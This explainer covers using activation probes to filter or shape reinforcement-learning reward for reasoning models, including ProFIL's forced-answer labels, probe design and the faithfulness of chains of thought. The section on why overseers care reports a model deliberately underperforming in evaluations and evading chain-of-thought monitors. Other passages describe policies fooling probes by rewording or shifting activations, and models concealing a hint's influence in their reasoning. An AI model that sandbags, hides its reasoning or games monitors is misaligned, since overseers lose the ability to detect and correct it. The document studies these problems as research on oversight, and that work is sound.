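# Using activation probes to shape reward in reinforcement learning for language models

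## Background: reinforcement learning, reasoning text and probes

An activation probe is a small classifier that takes a neural network's internal state as input and estimates some property of what the network is processing, such as whether a claim is true or a request is harmful. Researchers have mostly used probes to study language models or monitor them in operation. In 2026 several groups used probe scores in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model's outputs are scored and its weights are updated to make high-scoring outputs more likely. One example is ProFIL (Probe-Filtered Reinforcement Learning), described in *Drop the Act* (Parekh and Goyal, 2026). Its probe estimates how much of a model's written reasoning comes after the point where the model could already have answered, and ProFIL gives no reward to outputs with too much of this text.

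### Rewarding correct answers

A chain of thought is the text a language model writes before its final answer, and reasoning models write long ones. In Parekh and Goyal's experiments, the conventionally trained models' chains of thought averaged about 2,400 characters on grade-school mathematics and about 12,400 characters (several printed pages) on competitive programming.

When a program can check the answer to a task, developers can use that program, called a verifier, to train language models. The verifier compares a numerical answer with the reference answer, or runs submitted code against test cases, and returns a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model being trained is called the policy. A rollout is one complete output from the policy, including both the reasoning and the answer.

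Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, turns these rewards into weight changes. Parekh and Goyal, who build on it, cite the DeepSeekMath paper of 2024 for the method. For each prompt the policy produces K rollouts, and GRPO compares each of them with the rest of its group. The comparison yields the rollout's advantage, a number that fixes how strongly the update makes that rollout more likely (if the number is positive) or less likely (if it is negative):

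Aₖ = (rₖ − μ) / (σ + ε)

Here rₖ is the reward of rollout k, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. The tiny constant ε is included only to prevent division by zero.

If five rollouts in a group of eight, the size Parekh and Goyal use throughout, reach the correct answer, the mean reward is 5/8, or 0.625, and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.625 × 0.375, about 0.484. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of 0.375 / 0.484 = +0.775, and each wrong one gets −0.625 / 0.484 = −1.291. (These figures use a standard deviation that divides by eight. Some software divides by seven, which gives +0.725 and −1.208.) The eight advantages sum to zero, as they do in every group.

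A rollout's advantage depends on the rewards of the other rollouts in its group. If only one of the eight had been correct, its advantage would have been +2.646, against −0.378 for each of the seven failures, so a rare success has a large effect on the weights. If all eight had been correct, every reward would have equalled the mean, so every advantage would have been zero and the prompt would have contributed nothing to the update.

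GRPO assigns a single advantage to the whole rollout, so every token (a word or a piece of a word) in a correct rollout gets the same +0.775. Suppose one of the five correct rollouts stops as soon as it has derived the answer, while another derives the answer and then repeats the derivation twice under new headings. Both have the same advantage, so the update reinforces the repetitions along with the derivation. Nothing in GRPO with a verifier directly favours or discourages padding, but if padded rollouts happen to be correct more often than unpadded ones, training will favour padding.

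### Three senses of faithful reasoning

People who read a chain of thought generally hope that it is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model got to its answer. That hope runs together several properties which Parekh and Goyal take care to separate. A small example shows the difference. A prompt asks what 30 eggs cost if a dozen cost 4 dollars, and a model writes four steps:

1. Thirty eggs are two and a half dozen.
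2. Two and a half times 4 is 10.
3. As a check, 4/12 and 10/30 both come to about 33 cents an egg.
4. So the answer is 10 dollars.

Temporal faithfulness concerns whether the model keeps writing after its answer is available. A model forced to answer right after step 2 would presumably give 10, so steps 3 and 4 come after the answer is available. The temporal measure counts the check in step 3 as surplus, even though a reader might find it useful.

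Reasoning is logically faithful if the written steps entail the answer, as they do here. If step 2 had said that two and a half times 4 is 12 and the model had still answered 10 dollars, the answer would have been right, but the steps would not have entailed it. This property is independent of the temporal one because, as Parekh and Goyal point out, a valid proof can end with a long restatement, and a short invalid proof can stop at the right point.

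Causal faithfulness concerns whether the written steps produced the answer. The model may have settled on 10 before writing them, perhaps because its training data contained many similar problems, and the four steps may have had no influence on the result. Reading the text more closely cannot show whether this happened. A common test plants a hint to the answer in the prompt and checks whether the reasoning mentions it. Zaman and Srivastava (2026), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, caution against relying on that test alone, because reasoning that omits the hint can still be faithful. They recommend adding methods that intervene, such as corrupting part of the reasoning and measuring the effect on the answer.

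A verifier of final answers cannot distinguish these cases, because the final answer is its only input. It returns 1 for the four-step chain, the chain that ends at step 2, the chain with the false product, and the chain that played no part in the computation. Optimising this reward more thoroughly does not help, because the reward contains no information about which case occurred.

The temporal property is the easiest of the three to measure automatically. An experimenter can stop the reasoning at any step, force the model to answer, and check that answer with the ordinary verifier. ProFIL uses this technique, called forced answering, to obtain its labels. Parekh and Goyal themselves acknowledge that forced answering detects when a correct answer becomes extractable, but not whether the visible reasoning entails the answer or caused it. A model could therefore improve greatly on their measure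 and remain as unfaithful as before in the other two senses.

### Why overseers care about the text

Developers now use chains of thought to monitor models for safety. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (3 September 2026) reports that the company monitors everything the model does in a task, including its chain of thought, during internal development and deployment. It also reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what appears in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. In tests that pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes evaded the monitors when asked to carry out certain acts of sabotage.

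These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall, and that it has found no evidence of reasoning concealed in a private code. Still, the company concludes that auditing needs techniques beyond reading the chain of thought.

Reasoning text written after the answer was available is a less serious problem than concealment, and a method that removes one may not affect the other. Such text still hinders oversight, because someone who reads a long deliberation to learn how a model decided will be misled if the decision came in the first third and the rest is presentation. Parekh and Goyal, who call such text "reasoning theater", point out two further practical problems. It puts misleading examples into the data for reward models that grade reasoning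 step by step, and it uses up computation, which matters most when a model acts as an agent on a limited budget.

### Activations and probes

As a language model processes text, each layer computes a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. These vectors are the model's activations. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the size that Parekh and Goyal use for two of their four task domains, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, so a rollout of a thousand tokens yields 32,000 vectors. The model computes its next token from the information in these vectors, and much of that information never appears in the text.

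A probe is a classifier trained on these vectors while the model itself stays unchanged. The experimenter starts with labeled texts, for example 1 if a passage contains a false claim and 0 if it does not. They run the texts through the model, record the activations at a chosen layer, and fit a function that predicts the labels from the activations. The simplest design, the linear probe, takes a weighted sum of the numbers in one vector and maps it to a value between 0 and 1 that can serve as a probability. More elaborate probes learn which tokens in a passage to weight before they score it.

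The approach works because language models represent many abstract properties of text in a form that a simple function can detect. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) calls these representations features, and cites evidence that a model can track a concept internally even when it cannot put the concept into words accurately. A small probe can therefore extract a judgement that the model would get wrong if asked. The probe also takes much less compute to run than a second language model acting as judge.

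If a probe predicts a label well across varied contexts, the activations contain information about that label, but the model may not use it. Prasad and colleagues reserve the stronger claim for cases in which an experimenter alters the representation and the model's behaviour changes systematically in response. A probe that recognises text written after the answer was available might be detecting the model's settled belief, or something that tends to accompany such text, like a summarising tone. Either is good enough for monitoring. The difference begins to matter once the probe's score affects training, because a policy can drop the tone without changing anything else.

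Papers on probes usually report accuracy as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots detections against false alarms. AUROC is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. For example, a probe might score three positive examples at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two negative ones at 0.5 and 0.1. The positive example scores higher in five of the six possible positive-negative pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.5), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

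AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving all five scores in the example leaves it at 0.83, but a rule that acts on any score of 0.5 or more, which used to catch two of the three positives and one negative, now catches nothing. A system that compares probe scores with a fixed threshold therefore needs calibrated scores, which a high AUROC does not guarantee. If a probe is calibrated, about 70 per cent of the examples it scores at 0.7 should be positive. Prasad and colleagues check both the AUROC and the calibration of their probes.

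### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A classifier used as a reward agrees with the property it stands for on examples like those in its training data, but reinforcement learning changes the policy, which starts to produce other kinds of output. The update reinforces any output that scores well, including outputs that do so only because the classifier is wrong about them. Longer or stronger optimisation is likely to find more such outputs.

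A verifier is also only a proxy for the intended goal. In Parekh and Goyal's programming task, any code that passes more than half of its test cases receives the reward, even if it has a serious bug. But this rule is fixed and can be inspected, whereas a learned reward can be wrong on inputs that nobody has thought to check. Prasad and colleagues attribute the weakness of large reward models to their flexibility, since many functions fit the same limited set of human judgements and training may settle on one that is wrong on other inputs. They argue that probes are less prone to this problem because a probe is a very simple function of features the model already has, which leaves few ways to fit the data wrongly.

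A probe's simplicity does not by itself make it safe to use as a reward. In a Stanford student project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained a model with half a billion parameters on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, and found that a simple linear probe on its activations could identify correct solutions almost perfectly. When they added the same probe to the reward, performance collapsed. The models were very small (the replication used 1.5 billion parameters) and the task was a single puzzle, so the result is little guide to how often such failures occur. It does establish that a probe can be nearly perfect before training and still be unsafe to use during it. Yeung and Ramaswamy attribute the difference between safe and unsafe use to the design of the reinforcement learning around the probe.

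The law applies to filters as well as rewards. Withholding reward from rollouts with high probe scores optimises for low scores, and a policy can lower its score by dropping the unwanted text or by writing it in a form that the probe doesn't detect. If the probe reads the policy's own activations, training can also lower the score by changing the activations while the text stays the same.

### Two systems from 2026

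RLFR (Reinforcement Learning from Feature Rewards) is the earlier of the two main systems in this subject. Prasad, Watts and five colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, published it in February 2026. They wanted to reduce false factual claims. Because no easy-to-run verifier exists for such claims, they used probe scores directly as the reward.

Parekh and Goyal released ProFIL in May 2026, after RLFR, and later revised the paper. ProFIL adopts RLFR's style of attention probe but gives it a smaller role. The verifier still supplies the reward, and the probe only determines which rollouts keep it.

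ProFIL also appeared at ICML 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning. The conference's entry for *Drop the Act* contains only a title and an abstract and doesn't name a track or workshop, so the paper may not have gone through main-conference review. The abstract in that entry reports a gain of 24 percentage points in faithful reasoning on programming problems, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as an independent judge. The revised paper reports the same gain but names GPT-4.1 as the judge.

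## Labelling steps as before or after commitment

ProFIL trains its probe on a large set of reasoning steps, each labelled as coming before or after the correct answer became available. *Drop the Act* explains that ProFIL produces these labels without human annotators. It applies forced answering, a protocol from Lanham and colleagues' 2023 work on measuring faithfulness, to chains of thought written by the base model (the model before this reinforcement learning).

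### From forced answers to labels

For a single chain the procedure runs as follows.

1. Split the chain into steps. In the paper's worked examples each paragraph is a step.
2. Cut the chain after the first step and append an instruction to stop reasoning and give a final answer in a box.
3. Let the model answer in at most 64 tokens with greedy decoding, which means that it takes its most probable token each time.
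4. Check the answer with the verifier.
5. Repeat the cut, the instruction and the check at every later step boundary.
6. Find the first step after which the forced answer is correct. This is the commitment point, c. Label every later step 1 (post-commitment), and label step c and all earlier steps 0.

In the egg problem from the previous section, a model might answer 30 or 2.5 if stopped after step 1. The commitment point is step 2, and the labels for the four steps are 0, 0, 1 and 1.

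Step 4 needs a different check in each of the four task domains:

| Domain | Task | What counts as a correct forced answer |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems | The number in the box matches the reference answer |
| MMLU-Redux | Multiple-choice questions in 57 academic subjects | The letter matches the reference letter |
| LiveCodeBench | Competitive programming | The code runs and passes more than half of its test cases |
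| ToolUse | Multi-step tasks in which the model calls software tools | The tool's name and arguments match the reference (a fallback only) |

For ToolUse, *Drop the Act* first searches for a completed tool call, which is a structured block that names a tool and its arguments, followed by the marker that ends the reasoning or the turn. The first step with such a call becomes the commitment point, and forced answering is used only if there is no such step. The paper describes no check that the call is correct, so the label marks the end of the first plan, even if that plan is wrong. If a model completes a call to the wrong tool and then makes a second plan that finds the right one, the second plan counts as post-commitment.

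A smaller problem arises in programming, where ProFIL runs tests instead of comparing boxed answers. The paper doesn't mention raising the 64-token limit for programs, and 64 tokens are only enough for a program of a few short lines. If the limit did apply, the commitment point would come late or never on problems with longer solutions, no matter how early the model had found the algorithm.

The labels of a chain with T steps then give its performativity ratio:

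performativity ratio = (T − c) / max(T − 1, 1)

One of the paper's GSM8K chains has 11 steps, and its forced answer is first correct after step 5. Six steps follow, so the ratio is (11 − 5) / (11 − 1) = 0.60. At most T − 1 steps can follow the commitment point, so the ratio is 1 if the answer was available after the first step and 0 if it became available only at the last. The "max" prevents division by zero in a chain of one step. If no forced answer is ever correct, the chain counts as uncommitted and its ratio is 0. (The ratios in the paper's results have the same name but come from probe scores.)

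The ratio counts steps regardless of their length. A three-step chain with a one-line restatement at the end scores 0.50, and so does an 11-step chain with five paragraphs of repetition.

### Corrections before and after the commitment point

Reasoning models often make a mistake and then correct it, and a filter that discouraged this would be harmful. Two GSM8K examples in *Drop the Act* show how the labels can preserve such corrections.

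In the first, a character named Polly wants to know how far outside a dragon's reach she can stand and still hit it with a javelin. At step 1, the model works out that a magic gem gives her a range of 1,200 feet. If forced to answer there, it gives 1,200, an intermediate quantity. At step 2, it subtracts the dragon's reach of 1,000 feet, and the forced answer becomes 200, which is correct. Step 2 is therefore the commitment point, and only step 3, a restatement, gets label 1.

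The second problem, about Post-it notes, requires solving 80 + x = 243. In its first step, the model only reads off the initial count, and the forced answer after that step is 80. It builds the equation over the next five steps. In the seventh, it solves for x, and the forced answer becomes 163, which is correct. All seven steps get label 0.

The steps that correct an answer don't get label 1 because the commitment point is the first *correct* forced answer. If it were the first forced answer of any kind, it would fall at the wrong answers of 1,200 feet and 80 notes, and the steps that corrected them would be marked as surplus. The paper concludes that using the first correct answer preserves self-correction "by construction".

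That holds only for corrections that come before the first correct forced answer. Suppose a chain gives the right answer when forced to answer after step 4, switches to a wrong one at step 6 and corrects it at step 9. Its commitment point is step 4, so the correction gets the same label as a needless restatement.

In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) provide some evidence on how long a correct answer lasts. They gave problems from MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, to a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same DeepSeek-R1-Distill family as ProFIL's models. They forced an answer every 512 tokens and found 379 chains with a correct answer within the first 2,048 tokens. From the first checkpoint with a correct answer in each chain, they sampled four new continuations. All four ended with the correct answer in 348 of the 379 chains. On average, continuing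 lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points.

The losses were concentrated in a few problems. In 12 of the 379 cases, the original chain had ended with a wrong answer. Only 47.9 per cent of the new continuations from those checkpoints ended correctly, against 98.0 per cent from all the others. Once this model gives its first correct forced answer, its final answer is usually correct too, and further reasoning seldom improves the result. This supports ProFIL's premise that most later steps add nothing to correctness. But the experiment compares only the checkpoint with the end of the chain, so a continuation that switched to a wrong answer and then back to the correct one would count as having kept it.

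### Where the labels can mislead

Probes can predict ProFIL's labels with an AUROC above 0.92 in every domain, but this shows only that the labels follow a learnable pattern. If the labels mark the wrong steps, a probe that predicts them accurately will reproduce those errors.

The labels miss rationalisation of wrong answers, which overseers would want to catch more than most other kinds. If a model settles on a wrong answer in its first step and spends ten more steps defending it, no forced answer is correct, so every step gets label 0. The chain's ratio is then 0, the same as for a chain that stops as soon as it has the right answer.

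The omission matters less during training, where the verifier gives wrong answers no reward anyway, than it does for measurement. If 40 of 100 chains reach a correct answer at some point and each of these has a ratio of 0.60, the average over all 100 is 0.24. If the model gets worse and only 20 chains reach a correct answer, the average falls to 0.12, although no chain has become more faithful. The omission may also affect what the probe learns. Label 1 occurs only in chains where the right answer turns up, so a probe could do fairly well by recognising problems the model can solve.

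Comparing each forced answer with the model's own final answer, right or wrong, avoids this problem. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) did this with the much larger models DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. It also gave the truncated text to a second language model, which had to name the answer the text had indicated so far, if any. The paper calls reasoning performative to the extent that forced answers, or probes, predict the final answer better than the second model can.

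By that definition, a chain is performative if the model settles on a wrong answer without stating it and then writes as if it were still deliberating. A chain that states its answer in the second step and then openly checks it is not performative, because the reader can see the answer too. ProFIL labels the first chain as not performative and the second, if its stated answer is correct, as performative.

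**Lucky guesses.** A model that guesses at random on a four-option question is right a quarter of the time. If its first three forced answers were independent random guesses, the chance that at least one was correct would be 1 − 0.75³, or 58 per cent. The true figure is probably lower, because forced answers from one chain are not independent and a model will often repeat its guess. But a single early correct guess permanently fixes the commitment point, so all the later reasoning that actually settles the question gets label 1.

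Guessing is still a problem when the answer is a number, though a smaller one. In the Post-it problem, the model's premature answer was a number copied from the question, and in another problem a copied number might be correct.

More frequent checks also give more chances for an early hit, and paragraph boundaries can be close together. Zhou and colleagues counted how many of 240 chains had a correct forced answer early but still ended wrong. In the same chains, they found 5 when checking every 1,024 tokens, 5 when checking every 512 and 7 when checking every 256. These counts are too small to give a reliable rate, but they suggest that labels made at different spacings are not strictly comparable.

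Experimenters could guard against lucky guesses by requiring the forced answer to stay correct over several boundaries, or by checking the model's confidence. Boppana and colleagues measure the probability of each of the four letters, which separates a guess at 30 per cent from a settled choice at 95 per cent. ProFIL's labels depend only on the most probable answer, which has to be correct just once.

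Forced answering shows only that the model can produce the correct answer, whereas the word "commitment" suggests that the model has already decided on it. Forcing an answer may itself help the model produce the correct one.

Models forced to stop reasoning often continue inside the answer. When Wu, Miroyan and colleagues interrupted models on mathematics and programming tasks in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025), final answers grew up to ten times longer because the reasoning had moved into them. A correct answer obtained this way is weak evidence of what the model had worked out before the interruption. ProFIL's limit of 64 tokens prevents long continuations but leaves room for a line of arithmetic. With that line, a model could finish the egg problem from step 1, which would put the commitment point one step too early.

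An answer that the model gives immediately may be only its leading candidate. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compares a model's answers to forecasting questions with and without a chain of thought. The answer given without reasoning matched the model's usual answer after reasoning on 67 per cent of the test questions. On about two-thirds of questions, reasoning concentrated probability on the leading candidate. Comparing only the top answers would miss this increase in certainty. Forecasting differs from mathematics, where a derivation can settle the answer, but multiple-choice questions on academic subjects may well resemble forecasting.

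Zhou and colleagues showed that a forced answer can differ from the one the model reaches if it continues. At 90 of their checkpoints where the model already had a correct answer, they inserted a sentence in which it seemed to notice an error and asserted a wrong answer. When forced to answer immediately afterwards, the model was correct in 32.2 per cent of cases and repeated the planted answer in 64.4 per cent. When it was free to continue, it ended with the correct answer 93.6 per cent of the time, against 94.4 per cent without the planted sentence.

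The forced answer mostly followed the last thing in the text, while the model's eventual answer hardly changed. Zhou and colleagues planted only wrong answers. If right answers have the same effect, a chain that mentions the right answer as one possibility among several could be labelled as committed at that mention, long before the model has any basis for choosing it.

In the 90 chains of the planted-error experiment, the first correct forced answer came before the planted sentence. ProFIL's rule would therefore give label 1 (post-commitment) to every step in which the model noticed the false claim and recovered. Most of the answers would have been wrong without those steps, which is evidence against the claim in *Drop the Act* that post-commitment steps contribute nothing to correctness.

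That error was artificial, but the same problem can occur in ordinary programming tasks. Code that passes six of ten test cases counts as correct, so it sets the commitment point. If the model then finds and fixes the bug behind the other four failures, the repair is labelled as surplus.

Boppana and colleagues measured how often models reconsider, backtrack or have a sudden realisation. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 responses to multiple-choice questions, a probe put at least 90 per cent on one answer throughout. Such events occurred at a rate of 0.020 per step in these confident responses and 0.045 per step in the rest, which suggests that many of them reflect real uncertainty. The evidence is weaker for single steps, because they found no consistent link between the moment of reconsideration and a shift in the probe's confidence.

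Their examples show how different two long chains can be. Asked what "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence in one of them stayed above 90 per cent. On a question about the output of a Python 3 program, the model first leaned towards the answer Python 2 would give. At step 38 it noticed the difference between the versions and changed its answer, and the probe's prediction changed with it. ProFIL's rule would handle both chains sensibly if the model's early answers were right in the first and wrong in the second. But it cannot distinguish a pointless third pass over the options from a check that could have caught a mistake and found none.

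### Two other meanings of "post-hoc"

*Drop the Act* describes ProFIL's target as post-hoc rationalisation. Other researchers use similar terms for different things, so results about one kind of post-hoc reasoning may not carry over to another.

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) define reasoning as post-hoc if the model's answer is determined before the chain of thought begins. They gave instruction-tuned models questions with two possible answers, such as whether a sentence about sports is plausible. They recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, the colon after "Let's think step by step", and then let the model reason and answer. They labelled each question with the model's own final answer, yes or no. They had shuffled which option appeared as A and which as B, so they converted the model's letter back to yes or no to prevent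 a probe from succeeding by predicting letters.

This gives one label per question, with no commitment point and no reference to the correct answer. The label alone doesn't identify a case as post-hoc, because every question gets a yes or a no regardless of when the model chose its answer. That evidence has to come from whether a probe can predict the label before the model writes any reasoning, and from tests on the text itself. For those tests, Cox and colleagues took chains that had led to correct answers, replaced the reasoning with either an ellipsis or a version containing a mistake that implied the opposite answer, and checked whether the final answer changed. If the answer stays the same with the ellipsis, the model did not need the text to reach it.

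Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, study reasoning that justifies a planted hint. They ask each multiple-choice question once without a hint and then once for every option with a hint in favour of that option. The hint may be an expert's supposed opinion, an earlier answer attributed to the model, or a tag in the prompt's metadata. Comparing the two answers gives the label:

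- *Motivated*: the model chose something else without the hint and switches to the hinted option.
- *Resistant*: the model chose something else without the hint and keeps to it.
- *Aligned*: the model chose the hinted option both times.

A few responses switch to a third option and fall outside the scheme. Motivated and aligned responses both end with the hinted answer, and their reasoning may look similar, so only the run without the hint distinguishes them.

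To find cases where the model conceals the hint's influence, Mirtaheri and Belkin drop any response whose reasoning contains the word "hint", "expert" or "metadata". They do not apply this filter when the hint is an earlier answer, because such a hint has no name that the model would be likely to mention. Some of the remaining responses in that group may therefore refer openly to the earlier answer.

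Mirtaheri and Belkin's labels don't depend on whether the answer is correct, but ProFIL's do. Suppose a hint persuades a model to change its answer, and the model writes ten steps supporting the new answer without mentioning the hint. Mirtaheri and Belkin would label the response motivated whether the hint was right or wrong. If the hint was right, the forced answer would probably be correct after the first step, and ProFIL's rule would label the other nine steps post-commitment. If the hint was wrong and no forced answer was correct, all ten steps would get label 0.

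## How a probe reads a reasoning step

ProFIL's probe, described in *Drop the Act*, predicts the step labels from the base model's activations. A reasoning step contains many tokens, and each token has an activation vector at every layer, so a probe's designer has to choose which vectors to use and how to combine them into one score.

### A weighted sum of one vector

A linear probe takes a single activation vector h and computes

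p = sigmoid(w · h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here w · h is the weighted sum, with one weight in w for each number in h, and b is a constant offset. A linear probe on the Llama model's 4,096-number vectors would have 4,097 adjustable numbers.

Suppose each vector had only three numbers. With h = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (0.8, 0.4, −1.2) and b = −0.1, the total is 1.6 − 0.4 − 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, and the sigmoid of 0.5 is 0.62. A probe trained on ProFIL's labels would give this token a 62 per cent probability of belonging to a post-commitment step.

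Training adjusts w and b to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is −ln(p) when the label is 1 and −ln(1 − p) when it is 0. The example above has a loss of 0.47 if its label is 1 and 0.97 if its label is 0. A confident error produces a much larger loss, such as 4.6 when p = 0.99 and the label is 0. Each update adds to every weight (label − p) times the matching number in h, multiplied by a small learning rate. If the label is 1 and the learning rate is 0.1, one update raises p from 0.62 to 0.68. Over many examples, the weights settle on a direction in activation space along which the two classes differ.

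Cox and colleagues find such a direction without iterative training. They average the activations of all training questions that the model went on to answer "yes", do the same for "no", and subtract one average from the other. A new question's score is the cosine similarity between its activation vector and that difference.

Researchers choose the layer mostly by trial. Boppana and colleagues trained one probe for each layer of DeepSeek-R1 and found that the model's final answer abruptly became decodable at about layer 20 and remained so up to layer 60. ProFIL uses two layers for each model, 13 and 19 for Llama-8B and 14 and 21 for Qwen-7B. *Drop the Act* describes the Qwen pair as covering "mid-network commitment and late elaboration", but its only evidence for this choice is that the resulting probes are accurate.

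Choosing a token is harder because the relevant information may be present at only some tokens. A designer can pick one token in advance or let the probe learn which tokens to use.

### Learning which tokens to weight

An attention probe takes the vectors of a whole span of text. It computes a key and a value from each token's activations. The key determines how much weight the token gets, and the value is what the token contributes to the result. The probe also has one or more learned queries, which are vectors that stay the same for every text. In the standard form, a query q gives token t the weight

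aₜ = exp(q · kₜ) / Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ)

where kₜ is the token's key and the sum runs over all tokens in the span. The weights are positive and add up to 1. The output for that query is the weighted average of the values, Σₜ aₜvₜ.

Suppose a span has three tokens whose products q · k are 0, 0 and 2, and whose values are the single numbers −1, −1 and 2. The weights are then 0.107, 0.107 and 0.787, and the weighted average is 1.36, which the sigmoid turns into 0.80. A plain average of the values would be 0, giving 0.50. The probe has learned to give more weight to tokens with keys like the third one's, which are informative, so the other two tokens have little influence.

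ProFIL's probe has eight such queries, called heads, each with its own output. Keys and values come from the base model's activations at the two chosen layers, normalised to a common scale. Each head has a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies its output, so training can switch a useless head nearly off. The probe adds up the gated outputs, reduces the sum to a single number with a final set of weights, and applies a sigmoid to get the step's score. Training one of these probes takes about two GPU-hours, compared with about 60 for each of the eight reinforcement learning runs.

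ProFIL's probe is not strictly linear. Its last operation is a weighted sum, but the attention weights depend on the activations, so the same token vector can contribute a lot in one step and almost nothing in another. A probe that averaged all the token vectors equally and then took a weighted sum would be linear. The difference matters because Prasad and colleagues' argument for RLFR, that probes are hard to fool, depends on the probes being simple, and ProFIL's probe is less simple than the word "probe" may suggest.

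*Drop the Act* does not specify whether the heads cover only the tokens of the step being scored or earlier tokens as well. Either way, the probe gets some earlier context, because the model computes each token's activations from all the text up to that point.

### When a single token is enough

Boppana and colleagues compared the two designs by training probes to predict which of four options DeepSeek-R1 would finally choose on MMLU-Redux questions, given its reasoning up to an arbitrary point. They averaged each probe's accuracy over all points in the chain and all test questions. The attention probe reached 87.98 per cent in its best layer. The linear probe, which had only the latest token's vector, reached 31.85 per cent, where chance was about 28 per cent. It did slightly better than chance in the later layers and towards the very end of the reasoning.

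Boppana and colleagues conclude that the model does not maintain its current answer at every token, so a probe has to find the tokens where the answer is represented. However, the gap between the attention probe and the linear probe may partly come from tuning. They tuned the training settings for the attention probe, whose accuracy ranged from 25 to 88 per cent depending on those settings, and reused them for the linear probe, which might have done better with settings of its own. The attention probe could also use all the text so far, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of more tokens from the benefit of learned weights. A linear probe on the average of all the tokens would have helped to separate them.

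Their control experiment is also less informative than it may seem. They trained an identical attention probe on random labels, and it scored 28.24 per cent. They take this as a sign that the real probe only reads out information already in the activations. But random labels contain no information about the real answers, so even a probe that could solve the questions itself should score at chance after such training.

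Linear probes do much better when the experimenter knows where to look. Cox and colleagues, who always used the last token of the prompt, tested five instruction-tuned models, with 500 training and 500 test questions for each of four tasks:

| Task | AUROC across the five models |
|---|---|
| Does a sentence contain an anachronism? | 0.988 to 1.000 |
| Is a social action acceptable? | 0.993 to 0.998 |
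| Is a sentence about sports plausible? | 0.808 to 0.961 |
| Does a conclusion follow from the premises? | 0.688 to 0.878 |

In the first three tasks, a probe could usually decode the answer before the model wrote any reasoning. Reasoning also improved accuracy most on the logic task, so the lower figures there make sense if models work out those answers as they write. That explanation fits the differences between tasks better than the differences between models. Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning on the logic task (its accuracy rose from 65.4 to 89.6 per cent), yet its answers on that task were the easiest of any model's to predict in advance.

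The tests on the text mostly agree with the probes. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, at most 20 per cent of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Planting a mistake in the reasoning had more effect. On the anachronisms task, it changed between 52 and 78 per cent of the answers, even though the probes could predict the original answers almost perfectly. Reasoning can therefore change an answer even when that answer was available before the reasoning began.

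Reasoning driven by a planted hint is harder to predict. Mirtaheri and Belkin mainly use a non-linear probe called a Recursive Feature Machine, which scores a new activation vector by its similarity to the training examples. After each round of fitting, the probe measures which directions in activation space most affect its predictions and gives them more weight in the next round.

These probes, applied just before the reasoning began, had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.82 for predicting whether the model would switch to the hinted option. That is better than chance but far below the figures for anachronisms. The two results are not directly comparable, because the anachronism probe predicts an answer, while these probes predict whether a hint will change it. On responses that ended with the hinted answer, the probes applied before the reasoning did about as well as GPT-5-nano, a small language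 model that had read the full reasoning. Probes applied at the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5-nano.

Mirtaheri and Belkin also trained linear probes for comparison. These did worse than the non-linear probes in most cases, especially before the reasoning, but for Llama-3.1-8B they did better at the end of the reasoning.

Another of their experiments suggests that the position of the token matters more than the shape of the classifier. They trained probes to recover which option the hint had favoured, using only responses that did not openly mention the hint. In layer 20 of Qwen-3-8B, on one set of questions, accuracy was 0.99 at the start of the reasoning, fell close to the chance level of 0.25 in the middle, and rose to 0.95 near the end. These probes were non-linear, so the limits of a weighted sum cannot explain the drop. The information was hard to recover from single tokens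 in the middle, but it may have remained available at earlier tokens, which an attention probe could have used.

### Probe, forced answer and written text

Boppana and colleagues compared their attention probe with forced answering and with a text monitor at the same points in the same reasoning chains. The monitor is a second language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, that gets only the written reasoning and replies "N/A" if the text does not yet indicate an answer.

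The questions came from two datasets. MMLU-Redux mostly tests recall, while GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics that usually need several steps of reasoning. On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answer predicted DeepSeek-R1's final choice with high accuracy from the beginning, and the monitor's accuracy caught up only as the text went on. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started with low accuracy and improved at similar rates.

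To quantify the difference, Boppana and colleagues divided each chain into twentieths and measured how fast each method's accuracy rose. The figures below are the average differences between the rate for the probe (or the forced answer) and the rate for the monitor. A value near 0 means the written text and the internal answer develop together.

| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
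|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA | 0.227 | 0.185 |

For DeepSeek-R1, the contrast between easy and hard questions is very large, which supports the view that the model often represents the answer to an easy question internally before its text reveals that answer. For GPT-OSS, the value on hard questions is still about half the value on easy ones. Its estimates are noisier because its chains have fewer steps, but the figures are not evidence that its text closely tracks its internal answer on hard questions.

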